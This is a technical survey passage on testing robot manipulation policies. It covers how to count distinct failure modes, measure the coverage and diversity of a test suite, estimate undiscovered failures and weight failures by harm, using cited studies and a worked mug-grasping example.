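Q-DEG gives a score of zero to scenes in which all four rollouts fail because it needs successful rollouts for fine-tuning, and because such scenes may be impossible. For a tester, this rule has an awkward effect. If the true failure rate is p, the average share of failures is p, but with probability p⁴ all four rollouts fail and the score drops from 1 to 0. The expected score is therefore

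expected score = p − p⁴

The expected score is highest at a failure rate of about 63%. A scene that fails 90% of the time has an expected score of 0.24, about the same as one that fails 25% of the time. In the mug example, where the same situation always gives the same result, all 319 failing situations would score zero.

An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that the rule also discards feasible scenes. Zhao and colleagues sampled each parameter uniformly over its whole valid range, not just near the standard scene. In 3,200 rollouts, or 800 scenes, they found an average of 0 usable scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. The policies failed consistently in most of the other scenes. But π0.5 succeeded at least once in each of its 179 usable scenes, so at least 22% of the scenes in this range are feasible. π0-FAST failed throughout the same range, so many of its zero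 scores must have been for tasks that another policy could do.

The widely sampled scenes were also more useful for fine-tuning than their number would lead one to expect. After fine-tuning on about 179 of them, π0.5 averaged a 75.7% success rate across the four test sets, compared with 68.7% after fine-tuning on random scenes near the standard ones and 80.9% after fine-tuning on Q-DEG scenes. On the test scenes from pure failure search, it reached 60.2%, slightly more than the 58.0% with Q-DEG.

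### What the grid leaves out

With four rollouts per scene, 3,200 rollouts cover only 800 scenes, which can fill at most 8% of the 10,000 cells. If the scenes were placed uniformly at random on the grid, they would fill about 769 cells. Few scenes would share a cell, so the thresholds would have little effect and the archive score would be close to the sum of failure rates. The embeddings probably cluster in practice, but a 20 × 20 grid would still fit this budget better, with an average of two scenes per cell.

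The two axes also leave out about half of the variance. Two scenes can share a cell even if their full embeddings are far apart, and the directions with the most variance don't necessarily matter for the task. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest newer algorithms that can search the full embedding space without a grid.

Another limitation is that Q-DEG records activations only at the start of a rollout. Its choice of layer follows *SAFE* (2025), which describes a failure detector based on the same kind of activations. In a plot of π0-FAST's activations, those from failing rollouts fell in one region, even for different tasks. On tasks it had not trained on, the better of two versions of the detector gave a failed rollout a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the detector uses activations from the whole rollout so far. In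 one rollout, the activations moved into the failure region only after the robot dropped a pot halfway through, and an embedding from the first step could not have reflected that drop.

A measure based on states can cover the whole rollout and needs no access to the policy's network. In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) compute such a measure with two small neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to predict the first's output for every state the search encounters. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar states and shrinks as similar states recur, so the average error over a run measures how new that run is. The researchers used this score to guide tests of driving, aircraft collision avoidance and video games. Because the score depends on what the search has already encountered, it is better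 suited to choosing the next test than to comparing two finished suites.

### When the policy changes

Retraining changes a policy's activations, so a scene may move to another cell even though the scene itself hasn't changed. Placing old scenes in a new archive takes little compute because the embedding needs only the first step of a rollout, but measuring their new failure rates requires full rollouts. Switching to a different policy is a bigger problem because neither the distances nor the archive scores are directly comparable between policies. The embeddings of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT have different lengths, and Q-DEG fits its axes to each policy separately.

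A retrained policy may also stop failing on scenes that its earlier version failed on. π0.5 failed in 62% of the rollouts on Q-DEG's test scenes before fine-tuning, and in 38% after fine-tuning on random scenes alone. An old suite can therefore make a retrained policy look much safer than it is, because the search chose scenes that expose the old policy's weaknesses.

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with more than 100 policies for each of four small Atari-style games. They first searched for tests that made one policy fail, then ran those tests on 20 other policies of similar strength. The other policies' average failure rate ranged from 23.5% in Breakout to 87.7% in Space Invaders.

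To find tests that are useful for many policies, they ran each candidate on a selection group of up to 20 policies and scored it by

difficulty = share of policies that fail, or 0 if every policy fails

This rule also gives zero to tests that no policy passes, but a test that the policy under test always fails can still score high if another policy passes it. With 15 policies in the selection group, the 20 other policies failed the chosen tests at rates about 5 to 17 percentage points higher than they failed tests chosen with a single policy. Adding policies made the tests harder, but with diminishing returns, while the computation required grew in proportion to the number of policies.

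Difficulty alone produced lopsided suites. In the game Asterix, the 2,500 hardest tests had a failure rate of 95%, but a single policy accounted for 91% of all passes. Betten and colleagues therefore built an archive as well, with one axis for how much the policies' runs differed and another for how confident the policies were in their actions. They measured how evenly the passes were spread across the 20 policies with

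spread = −[sum over i of q_i × log q_i]

Here q_i is policy i's share of all passes. The value is 0 if one policy has all the passes and about 3.0 if all 20 have the same number. The archive spread the passes more evenly in all four games, and in Asterix the spread was almost uniform. In Seaquest, the value was still only 1.6, equivalent to about five policies sharing the passes equally.

An even spread suggests that the tests do not all favour the same policy. However, these results may not apply to robots, because the policies for each game shared a training method, while VLAs can differ in architecture and training data.

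### Differences the policy ignores

Using a policy's responses to measure the diversity of its own tests is circular. If the policy ignores a difference that matters, the measure assigns that difference zero distance, and the suite may omit the tests that would reveal the problem. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a generator of industrial robot tasks, argues that testers need to find variations that change what a policy must do. A measure of the policy's response shows only what the policy does, which may stay the same when the task requires something different.

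A policy may behave in much the same way when its instruction changes. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one set of LIBERO tasks hardly changed. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four policies with instructions that named a different object in the same scene. The robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of the trials. A measure based on the gripper's path would treat the two instructions as near-duplicates, although the robot succeeds with only one of them.

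Activations can also fail to distinguish inputs that differ. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that they could change what almost any image depicted without changing an image classifier's hidden activations. A related problem is *feature collapse*, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same internal representation as familiar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports that constraining the representation during training can prevent this, but a tester usually receives a policy that is already trained.

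The main reply to the objection is that a policy's activations often retain information that its behaviour does not reflect. Jiang and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the named object from the policies' activations, and the probes were highly accurate even though the robots reached for the wrong object. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) likewise reports that probes can easily identify instructions that have little effect on a VLA's behaviour. An embedding can therefore distinguish two situations in which the robot moves identically.

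This only partly answers the objection, because a probe can detect a difference that barely affects the overall distance. Jiang and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, the activations grouped increasingly by scene and less by the named object. Suppose two scenes lie ten cells apart in an archive, but naming another object moves the embedding by only a tenth of a cell along one axis. A probe could learn to detect that shift, but the two instructions would land in the same cell about nine times in ten.

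How much a policy ignores the instruction also depends on its training data. In Jiang and colleagues' tasks, each scene normally came with one target, so a policy could learn to choose the object from the scene alone. Jang and colleagues used LIBERO-Goal, in which ten tasks share one layout, and found that the instruction determined which task two GR00T policies carried out. But all six policies they tested still started moving in every episode when the instruction was empty. A policy may therefore respond to one change in the instruction and ignore another.

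Using several policies helps if they ignore different things, but all four in the study by Jiang and colleagues mostly reached for the original object. A more reliable safeguard is to list in advance changes that should alter the robot's behaviour, and to test them regardless of the embeddings. For the mug task, a tester could place a bowl beside the mug and ask for each in turn. If the robot picks up the mug both times, the small distance between the two runs indicates a failure and is not a reason to drop one of the tests.

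## Counting distinct failure modes

A tester who wants to know how many different weaknesses a suite has exposed can count the failure modes directly. This was easy in the mug example because the triggers were given. In practice, a tester has only the failed rollouts and needs a rule for deciding which ones share a failure mode. Researchers have used several rules, which give different counts.

### Violated requirements

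The most transparent rule groups failures by the requirements that the robot violated. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, describe a tool that turns each requirement into a formula over simulator quantities, such as the tilt of a bowl, and computes a *robustness score* for it at every time step. The score is positive if the robot meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't, and its size gives the margin. The score for a whole task is the lowest of the individual scores:

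task score = min(score 1, score 2, …, score m)

The set of negative scores works as a signature for the failure. With m requirements, there are 2^m − 1 possible signatures.

In one test, a robot had to stack three bowls and return its arms to the starting position. The VLA π0.5 failed in six of 25 layouts, and the benchmark gave all six failures the same partial score of 15 out of 100. Checking each requirement separately divides these failures into three modes. In one failure the bowls were stacked but the arms did not return, in another the arms returned but the bowls had tipped over, and in the other four neither requirement was met.

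The number of distinct failure modes depends on how the tester writes the requirements. On a task with a stove, OpenVLA-OFT completed 49 of 50 rollouts, but 42 of those 49 exceeded an additional contact force limit of 140 newtons. Mensah and Kress-Gazit then replaced this limit with two conditions: the force must stay below 280 newtons, and any force above 140 must drop back within half a second. Only 15 rollouts violated the new conditions, but they showed three failure modes instead of one (12 had a long press, one had a short spike, and two had both).

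Failures with the same signature can also be quite different. When OpenVLA had to put a chocolate pudding in a basket, it once left the pudding 14.9 mm short of the accepted area and once put a juice carton in the basket instead. Both rollouts violated the same requirement. A tester could separate them by their margins (−14.9 mm and −448.5 mm), but would have to choose a cut-off.

### Clusters of execution traces

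Another rule compares the agent's trajectories in failed rollouts. *The Pursuit of Diversity* introduces INDAGO-Nexus, which searches for environments that are likely to make a policy fail and that differ from those it has already selected. To count distinct failures, the researchers record the agent's position over time, pad the shorter traces with zeros, compress the traces with principal component analysis and group them into K clusters with K-means. Each cluster counts as one failure type.

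They choose K with the *silhouette score*. For one trace, let a be its average distance to the other traces in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all traces is close to 1 if the clusters are compact and well separated. The researchers increase K only if this average improves by at least 20%, to avoid splitting clusters because of noise. This threshold makes the count conservative. An average that starts at 0.5 can pass it at most three times, because a fourth improvement of 20% would take the average above its maximum of 1.

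INDAGO, the predecessor of INDAGO-Nexus, searches only for likely failures. Over 50 runs of a car-parking task, INDAGO found more failures than INDAGO-Nexus (a median of 14.5 against 10) but fewer types (5 against 7), so a tester who counted only failures would have preferred INDAGO.

The choice of trace matters as much as the choice of K. For a simulated humanoid, the researchers recorded only vertical movement, so falling forwards and falling backwards could look identical. Both tools found a median of one failure type for the humanoid. Padding, by contrast, can make the same failure look different if it happens later in the run.

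He and colleagues, who guided their tests by how unfamiliar the visited states were, used a simpler rule: they divided each dimension of the state space into equal bins and counted every occupied grid cell as a distinct type of crash.

### Labels from a vision-language model

A vision-language model can group failures by their apparent cause. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, gave a model selected video frames from around the moment of failure and asked it to explain what went wrong. A second model sorted the explanations into named groups several times, using differently worded prompts, and then merged the results into one list.

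They tested the method on RoboFail, a set of kitchen tasks for which experts had defined eight failure modes. In the 100 simulated videos, 76% of the explanations agreed with the experts' according to a language-model judge. The figure was 57% for videos of a real robot. To compare the groups with the experts' list, they had a language model rate the similarity of every group and every expert mode from 0 to 1, and computed

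taxonomy coverage = average over expert modes of the highest similarity to any group

Coverage averaged 0.90 for a single sorting and reached 1.00 after merging. A standard text-clustering method scored 0.625 on the same explanations. It made four clusters. The most frequent words in them were often objects, such as "bread" and "toaster", so it partly sorted the failures by what the robot was handling.

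A model can reach a coverage of 1.00 with the wrong number of modes, because one broad group can be the best match for several expert modes. One of the groups contained both failed grasps and dropped objects. Gupta and colleagues say that no single correct taxonomy exists, but theirs was useful. For a robot navigating offices, they collected extra training data in places that matched the discovered modes, and the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same amount of data from evenly spread places reduced it only to 34%.

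### Shared causes and shared repairs

Engineers usually care most about how many things they have to fix, which suggests counting two failures as the same if one repair removes both. Humeniuk, Reid and colleagues (2024) provide the data for such a count in *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators*. They simulated two robot arms, one with a suction gripper and one with a two-fingered gripper, that move boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet, using a vision network to locate the boxes.

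The researchers first described failures by five symptoms: a wrong box centre, a wrong box angle, a failed placement, a crooked placement and a stuck robot. They then retrained the vision network on the failures and near-failures and reran the same tests. All but two of the 1,397 tests with the suction gripper passed, as did all but two of the 206 with the two-fingered gripper. They traced the four remaining failures to two causes. Both arms sometimes shook before releasing a box, and the two-fingered gripper could not fit between boxes that were close together.

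The suction robot had two failure modes, poor vision and shaking, when failures were grouped by the repair they needed, but an average of nearly eight per run when they were grouped by combination of symptoms.

However, a repair can hide a separate cause. With the two-fingered gripper, 40 of the 61 original failures happened even though the network had located the box accurately enough. Retraining the network removed nearly all of these as well, probably because more precise vision left more room for errors elsewhere. The flaw in the robot's control remained, but counting by repairs would attribute those failures to vision.

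Replaying old failures is also an easy test for a repaired policy to pass. He et al. reran their whole search after retraining policies on the crashes it had found, and the search detected 73% fewer faults. The faults it still found may have been different failure modes, or variants of the old ones that the retraining did not fix.

### One dropped mug under every rule

Four invented rollouts from the mug task show how the rules differ. The mug stands at the back edge in all of them.

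- **A:** In side glare on a glossy table, the mug slips after rising 1 cm and lands upright.
- **B:** The light and table are the same but the camera is higher. The mug slips at the same height, tips over and rolls off the table.
- **C:** In dim light, the gripper closes on air just beside the mug.
- **D:** With a low camera and heavy clutter, the robot lifts a bowl in the centre of the table.

| Rule | Same failure as A | Modes in total |
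|---|---|---|
| Violated requirement: lift the mug 2 cm | B, C, D | 1 |
| The same, plus "the mug stays on the table" and "nothing else moves" | C | 3 |
| Path of the gripper | B, C | 2 |
| Path of the mug | C, D | 2 |
| Model's label: "grasping and control" or "perception" | B, C | 2 |
| Same trigger | B | 3 |
| Same repair: retraining on images in difficult light | B, C | 2 |
| Same cell in a grid of all five factors | none | 4 |

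The number of modes ranges from one to four, and rules that give the same number can group the failures differently. Grouping by the gripper's path puts the two dropped mugs together. Grouping by the mug's path separates them, because one fell to the floor and the other slipped only 1 cm. It puts the 1 cm slip with two rollouts in which the robot never touched the mug.

Grouping failures by trigger or repair comes closest to what an engineer needs, but it takes experiments or manual work for each group. Grouping by requirement or trace takes less work and is easier to reproduce. A reasonable compromise is to sort all failures by violated requirement, divide the large groups by trace, and inspect a few rollouts from each group by hand.

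### Cluster coverage and entropy

Once a rule has sorted the failures, the simplest measure is the number of modes, S. To compare several generators, researchers often pool all their failures, cluster them together and compute

cluster coverage = (clusters that a generator reaches) / (clusters found by all generators together)

The other common measure is *entropy*. It is the same measure of evenness that Betten and colleagues applied to passes, but scaled to run from 0% (all failures in one cluster) to 100% (equally many in each). If p_k is the share of a generator's failures in cluster k, and there are K clusters,

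entropy = −[sum over k of p_k × log p_k] / log K

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) used both measures for the original INDAGO. On the parking task, a hill-climbing version had a trace coverage of 66%, compared with 41% for random sampling, and an entropy of 59%, compared with 23%. Over ten runs, only the difference in entropy was statistically significant.

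Entropy can fall when a suite improves. Suppose a mug suite contains one rollout of each of the three failure modes, so its entropy is 100%. If the tester adds 97 more rollouts in which the gripper misses the mug, entropy drops to 10%, even though the suite still contains all three modes.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of searching for failures in self-driving software, and its results show how far the two measures can diverge. The first method used only a fast, simple simulator, and the second used only a slow, realistic one. The third skipped the realistic simulator whenever a *surrogate*, a model trained to predict the outcome, was confident enough. The fourth, SimFusion, predicted whether the two simulators would agree and used the fast one if so. The table gives the results for a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses the road. Failure counts are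 averages over six runs, and the researchers confirmed each failure in the realistic simulator.

| Method | Failures | Cluster coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 17 | 23% | 64% |
| Realistic simulator | 76 | 60% | 80% |
| Surrogate | 164 | 11% | 91% |
| SimFusion | 247 | 94% | 43% |

The surrogate method found more than twice as many failures as the realistic simulator alone but reached less than a fifth as many clusters. It still had the highest entropy because its failures were spread evenly over the few clusters it reached. SimFusion reached almost every cluster but had the lowest entropy.

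The surrogate's 91% also suggests that the researchers normalised entropy differently from the formula above, probably by dividing by the logarithm of the number of clusters each method reached. With the formula above, an even spread over 11 of 100 pooled clusters, for example, would give only 52%. Coverage is the more useful of the two numbers for a tester who wants to know which failures a suite has missed.

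### Failure sparseness

Some measures use the distances between failures and need no clusters. Humeniuk and colleagues computed *failure sparseness*, the average distance from each failed test to the failed test farthest from it:

sparseness = (1/N) × [sum over i of max over j of distance(i, j)]

One study compared a genetic search, which combines and modifies earlier tests that misled the vision network, with random tests. Each method had five runs of 220 tests per robot.

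| Robot | Search | Failures | Sparseness of inputs | Symptom combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction gripper | Random | 532 | 0.406 | 7.6 |
| | Genetic | 794 | 0.488 | 7.8 |
| Two-fingered gripper | Random | 27 | 0.188 | 2.4 |
| | Genetic | 34 | 0.235 | 2.8 |

The genetic search found more failures, and their inputs were significantly farther apart. The last column, which the paper also calls a sparseness, appears to show the average number of distinct symptom combinations per run. The differences in that column were not statistically significant, so more varied failing inputs did not clearly produce more kinds of failure.

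The formula may be partly responsible, because it uses only the distance to the farthest test. In the earlier example with four task descriptions, the two tight pairs have a sparseness of 0.99, while the four evenly spread tasks have only 0.67. A suite with a hundred near-copies of one failure would also score highly if it contained one distant test.

### Distance to a reference set of failures

Cluster coverage compares a generator only with failures that some generator has found. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, instead approximated the set of all failing inputs. They ran the system on a regular grid of inputs and kept the failures as a reference set Z. If A is the set of failures a generator has found, their *Coverage Inverted Distance* (CID) is

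CID = (1/|Z|) × [sum over z in Z of the distance from z to the nearest test in A]

A low value means that every known failing input has a found failure nearby.

They tested an automated parking system with three inputs: the car's speed, a pedestrian's speed and the time at which the pedestrian starts walking. They simulated every combination of 25 values per input, which took 15,625 simulations and about 43 hours, and 558 of the simulations failed. They then ran each search method for 2,000 tests. NSGA-II (a genetic algorithm) and OMOPSO (which imitates a swarm) are both *Pareto-based*, meaning they look for tests that no other test beats on one objective without being worse on another. The objectives were a small distance to the pedestrian and a high speed at the closest point.

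| Search | Failures in one run | Average CID over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 89 | 0.073 |
| OMOPSO | 57 | 0.106 |
| NSGA-II with added diversity | 137 | 0.153 |
| NSGA-II | 429 | 0.231 |

NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures as random search but covered the failing inputs far worse, because its failures lay close together. It did worse even though an additional failure can never raise CID, for which lower values mean better coverage. Neither Pareto-based search covered failing inputs better than random search under any of three definitions of failure, and the same was true for a system that recognizes handwritten digits. Adding diversity as an objective only narrowed the gap.

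Sorokin, Safin and Nejati give a geometric explanation. With two objectives, the best trade-offs lie along a line but the failures fill an area, so a search that converges on the line leaves most of the area unexplored.

Random search loses its advantage when failures are rare. Under the strictest definition of failure, only 0.4% of the grid failed. Random search found 10 failures in one run and NSGA-II found 111. The difference in their CID was no longer statistically significant. If one test in 100,000 failed, 2,000 random tests would usually find no failures.

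CID also measures how well a suite covers failing inputs, so a suite can score well without finding every failure mode. The mug example has 319 failing situations, of which 15 contain only the trigger for the dropped mug. Suppose a suite contains the other 304. Changing the light to dim in any of the 15 missing situations triggers another failure, so each is one factor away from a situation in the suite. If distance is the number of factors that differ, CID is 15/319, or 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 5. This is almost perfect, although the suite has missed a third of the failure modes.

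The researchers recommend CID only for comparing search algorithms on small problems, because a tester who could build the reference set would already know roughly where the failures are.

### How clustering changes the ranking of generators

Which generator looks best can depend on the number of clusters. He et al. counted crash types with 5, 10 and 100 bins per dimension. The table shows the averages for a driving policy trained by imitation. CureFuzz is their own method, and MDPFuzz and G-Model are earlier ones.

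| Method | Crashes | Types, 5 bins | Types, 10 bins | Types, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 86 | 9.0 | 14.4 | 21.6 |
| G-Model | 113 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 23.4 |
| CureFuzz | 181 | 10.0 | 27.5 | 60.0 |

MDPFuzz is ahead of G-Model with 5 or 10 bins and behind it with 100, although the differences at 10 and 100 bins are within the margins of error. CureFuzz leads at all three settings, but its advantage over MDPFuzz grows with the number of bins, from about 10% to almost 180%.

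If the cells are small enough, the number of types equals the number of crashes. In a game where several agents must avoid one another, G-Model found an average of 185.4 crashes, which fell into 184.6 types with 100 bins. CureFuzz scored only 85.3, although in one plotted run its crashes were more spread out than G-Model's, which were concentrated near the edges of the playing area.

The features used for clustering can also change the ranking. For a self-driving car, INDAGO-Nexus had much higher entropy than INDAGO when the researchers clustered the traces (72% against 34%) but slightly lower entropy when they clustered the inputs (57% against 62%).

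Pooling makes each generator's score depend on which other generators are in the pool. If a tester ran only the surrogate method from the *SimFusion* study, that method's cluster coverage would be 100% by definition. If the existing clusters stay fixed, adding a generator can lower the others' coverage but cannot change their ranking. In practice, researchers recluster the enlarged pool, which can move the cluster boundaries and change the ranking too. Generators that contribute the most failures have the most influence on those boundaries.

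The *SimFusion* study used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points and leaves isolated ones unassigned. It set the minimum cluster size to three failures for two scenarios and six for the third. A failure that occurred only once in the experiment could not form a cluster, so the study did not count rare failure modes.

As with cells and factors, testers should choose the clustering rule before they see the results. They can also report the ranking for several cluster counts.

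### Estimating the failure modes not yet seen

All these counts describe only failures already found. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited sample of animals. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed treating software testing as the discovery of species. In robot testing, each failed rollout corresponds to a sampled animal and each failure mode to a species.

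Let n be the number of failures, f1 the number of modes seen exactly once and f2 the number seen exactly twice. The *Good-Turing* estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is

chance of a new mode ≈ f1/n

This is because, if we remove one failure from the sample, its mode is new to the remaining n − 1 failures only if that mode occurred once in the full sample. This is true for f1 of the n failures.

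The *Chao1* estimate gives the total number of modes, including those not yet seen:

total modes ≈ S + f1²/(2·f2)

The second term comes from an inequality. Suppose mode k appears λ_k times on average, and its actual count varies randomly around this average (a Poisson distribution). The expected numbers of modes seen zero, one and two times are then

f0 = sum of e^(−λ_k), f1 = sum of λ_k·e^(−λ_k), f2 = sum of λ_k²·e^(−λ_k)/2

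The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives f1² ≤ f0 × 2·f2, so at least f1²/(2·f2) modes should be undiscovered. Chao1 therefore estimates the minimum number of modes, and it is most accurate when all modes are about equally common.

Suppose 40 failures fall into nine modes, four of them seen once and two seen twice. The chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is about 4/40, or 10%, and the estimated total is 9 + 16/4 = 13 modes.

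Both estimates depend on the rule for deciding whether two failures belong to the same mode. If a vision-language model gave the four single failures the same label, there would be six modes and f1 would be zero. The estimated chance of a new mode would fall to 0% and the estimated total to six. If every failure counted as its own mode, the estimated chance would be 100%, and Chao1 would be undefined because f2 would be zero. A clustering rule that ignores groups of fewer than three failures always sets f1 and f2 to zero, so neither estimate can be used with it.

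Small samples can mislead even with a good rule. If a tester draws 30 failures at random from the mug example, the sample has a 24% chance of containing none of the 15 situations whose only trigger is the dropped mug. It might instead contain 25 missed mugs and five wrong objects. Since f1 is then zero, the estimated chance of a new mode is also zero, but the true chance is 15/319, or about 5%.

A related estimate applies when no test has failed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the species can be any property of a test, such as the parts of a program it executes. If a fault would always show up as a new species, the chance of finding a new species is an upper bound on the chance of finding a fault. Suppose a robot passes 500 tests, which fall into 60 types of movement, five of them seen only once. The estimated chance that the next test fails is then at most 5/500, or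 1%. This bound does not hold if the robot can fail while making a familiar movement, for example by lifting the wrong object.

The formulas also assume that the tests are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which isn't true of a search that learns from its results. If the search keeps returning to a known weakness, few failure modes appear only once and the estimates are too low. If it avoids weaknesses it has already found, as Q-DEG does, many failure modes appear only once and the estimates may be too high. Random tests from the same generator are a safer basis for the estimates.

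Finally, the generator must be able to produce scenes that trigger every failure mode. If it never produces a glossy table, its tests can never make the robot drop the mug. After 10,000 random tests, the other two modes will have occurred hundreds of times each, so f1 will be zero and the tester will conclude that nothing is left to find. This is correct for scenes from that generator, but the robot will still drop the mug on a glossy table.

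## Which failures matter most

A count of failure modes gives the same weight to closing the gripper on air as to dropping hot coffee on someone. A tester can rank the modes by at least five criteria: how much harm the failure does, how often its trigger occurs in deployment, whether the task was feasible, whether the failure recurs on a real robot, and whether it points to a repair that engineers don't already know.

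The three modes in the mug example rank differently depending on which of these grounds is used. Suppose the robot will work in homes and the mugs hold hot coffee. The numbers below are invented, and in the third row we no longer assume that every situation is feasible.

| Ground | Missed mug | Wrong object | Dropped mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Share of tasks in homes with the trigger | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
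| Share of the mode's situations in which a person steering the robot succeeds | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Failures in 20 real trials with the trigger | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Repair | known (a lamp) | unknown | known (softer gripper pads) |

The dropped mug ranks first for harm, the missed mug for likelihood and recurrence on the real robot, and the wrong object for feasibility and lack of a repair.

If a task is impossible, the robot can be excused for failing it, but not for causing harm. A robot that can't see the mug should stop instead of sweeping its arm across the table. Q-DEG gives a score of zero to scenes where every attempt fails, so it could discard scenes like this one.

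### Harm

*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani et al., 2026) defines the impact of a failure as the probability that it harms something nearby, multiplied by the severity of that harm. For example, spilling hot coffee has a higher impact than spilling iced water when both are equally likely to hit someone.

They tested the idea with a simulated arm that carried an object along four paths, 60 times each. In each run, the gripper had a 25% chance of dropping the object at a random moment. Objects below the arm had a severity of 10 or 2. The average harm ranged from 0.27 on the safest path to 5.6 on the worst, a factor of about 20 for the same kind of failure. On two of the paths, the average harm was about 10 and 13 times what their formula had predicted. These averages are rough because each path had only about 15 drops, but they suggest that a single severity score for "dropped mug" leaves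 out a lot of the variation in harm.

The choice of weights can also produce odd results. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, the testers agreed on weights with experts at BMW. Recognising a child or a fastened seat belt counted for 0.10, and recognising a cola can or the driver's emotion counted for 0.05. A system that overlooked a child therefore lost as many points as one that got the cola can and the emotion wrong.

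Another option is to set a separate limit for each kind of failure. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a deployment test that allows a robot to drop up to 3% of objects but allows no collisions. However, a limit of zero is less strict when there are fewer tests. A robot that collides once in 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of completing 100 tests without a collision.

### Exposure and criticality

Engineers who test automated cars have separate terms for several of these grounds. In a review of the field, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, distinguish three quantities:

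- *Exposure* is how often a scenario occurs in real traffic.
- *Criticality* is how urgent the danger is, measured for example by the time left before a collision.
- *Outcome severity* is the damage if nobody avoids the danger, measured for example by the speed of impact.

The car safety standard ISO 26262 sorts situations into exposure classes, from E4 for those almost certain to occur during a single drive down to E1 for very unlikely ones, with a factor of ten between neighbouring classes. Situations that engineers consider incredible go in a further class, E0. A United Nations regulation requires automated cars to avoid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", which combines exposure with feasibility.

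Exposure is hard to estimate for combinations of factors. As de Gelder and colleagues note, researchers often assume that the factors are independent because estimating their joint distribution takes much more data. The 0.1% for the dropped mug could come from multiplying the rates of side glare (10% of tasks), a glossy table (20%) and a mug at the back edge (5%). But if people tend to push mugs to the back of glossy tables by sunny windows, the true figure could be as high as 5%, 50 times the estimate.

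Criticality can rank successful rollouts as well as failures. A mug that slips but stays in the gripper is a near miss, and a tester may want to try similar scenes. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply a different form of criticality to robots. They train a small network on past rollouts to score how likely a scene or disturbance is to make the policy fail, then use the scores to select training data. Their complete method, which also switches between two policies, reduced failure rates by 59% to 67% in walking and manipulation tasks and by 8% to 25% on VLA benchmarks. The score predicts failure but not harm, so it would not distinguish a missed mug from a dropped one. They also point out that some failures are unavoidable, so the riskiest scenes aren't always the most useful for training.

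### Weighted recall

Once each failure mode has a weight, a tester can ask how much of the total weight a suite has found:

weighted recall = (summed weight of the modes found) / (summed weight of all modes)

One reasonable weight for a failure is its expected harm per 1,000 tasks in homes, which is the number of those tasks with the trigger times the real failure rate times the severity. This is 50 × 0.9 × 1 = 45 for the missed mug, 5 × 0.3 × 3 = 4.5 for the wrong object, and 1 × 0.6 × 10 = 6 for the dropped mug, for a total of 55.5.

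| Suite | Share of modes found | Weighted recall | Weighted recall if a dropped mug has severity 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds only the missed mug | 33% | 81% | 41% |
| Finds the other two modes | 67% | 19% | 59% |

The first suite is better with the original weights, but the second is better if hot coffee counts for ten times as much. As with clustering rules, testers should therefore agree on the weights in advance.

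The denominator is known in this example because the example lists every mode. Researchers also know it, at least for the faults of interest, when they plant the defects themselves, and they can determine it for a small space by testing every situation. For a real policy, the denominator includes modes that no test has triggered, and nobody knows how many there are or how much harm they do. De Gelder and colleagues note that Alexander and colleagues rejected the number of failures found as a coverage measure for a similar reason. Estimators such as Chao1 don't solve the problem because they estimate the number of undiscovered modes but not their weights.

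Testers can still compare two suites for the same policy, because the unknown denominator is the same for both and cancels out. With the original weights, the first suite's recall is about 4.3 times the second's (45/10.5), however many other modes exist. But testers can't tell from this ratio whether either suite has found most of the failures that matter.

### The zero-failure bound

A tester who can't list every failure mode may still be able to limit how often the robot fails. Suppose the robot fails in a share p of all situations. It passes one random test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with confidence 1 − a, the tester needs enough passes to make this probability no larger than a:

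(1 − p)^n ≤ a

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(a). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the smallest sufficient number of tests is

n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a = 0.01 and p = 0.001, so n = 4.605/0.0010005, or 4,603 tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
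|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Here, 99% confidence means that a robot with a failure rate of 0.1% or more has at most a 1% chance of passing every test. A single failure invalidates the calculation. A tester who allows for one failure from the start needs about 6,600 tests to support the same claim.

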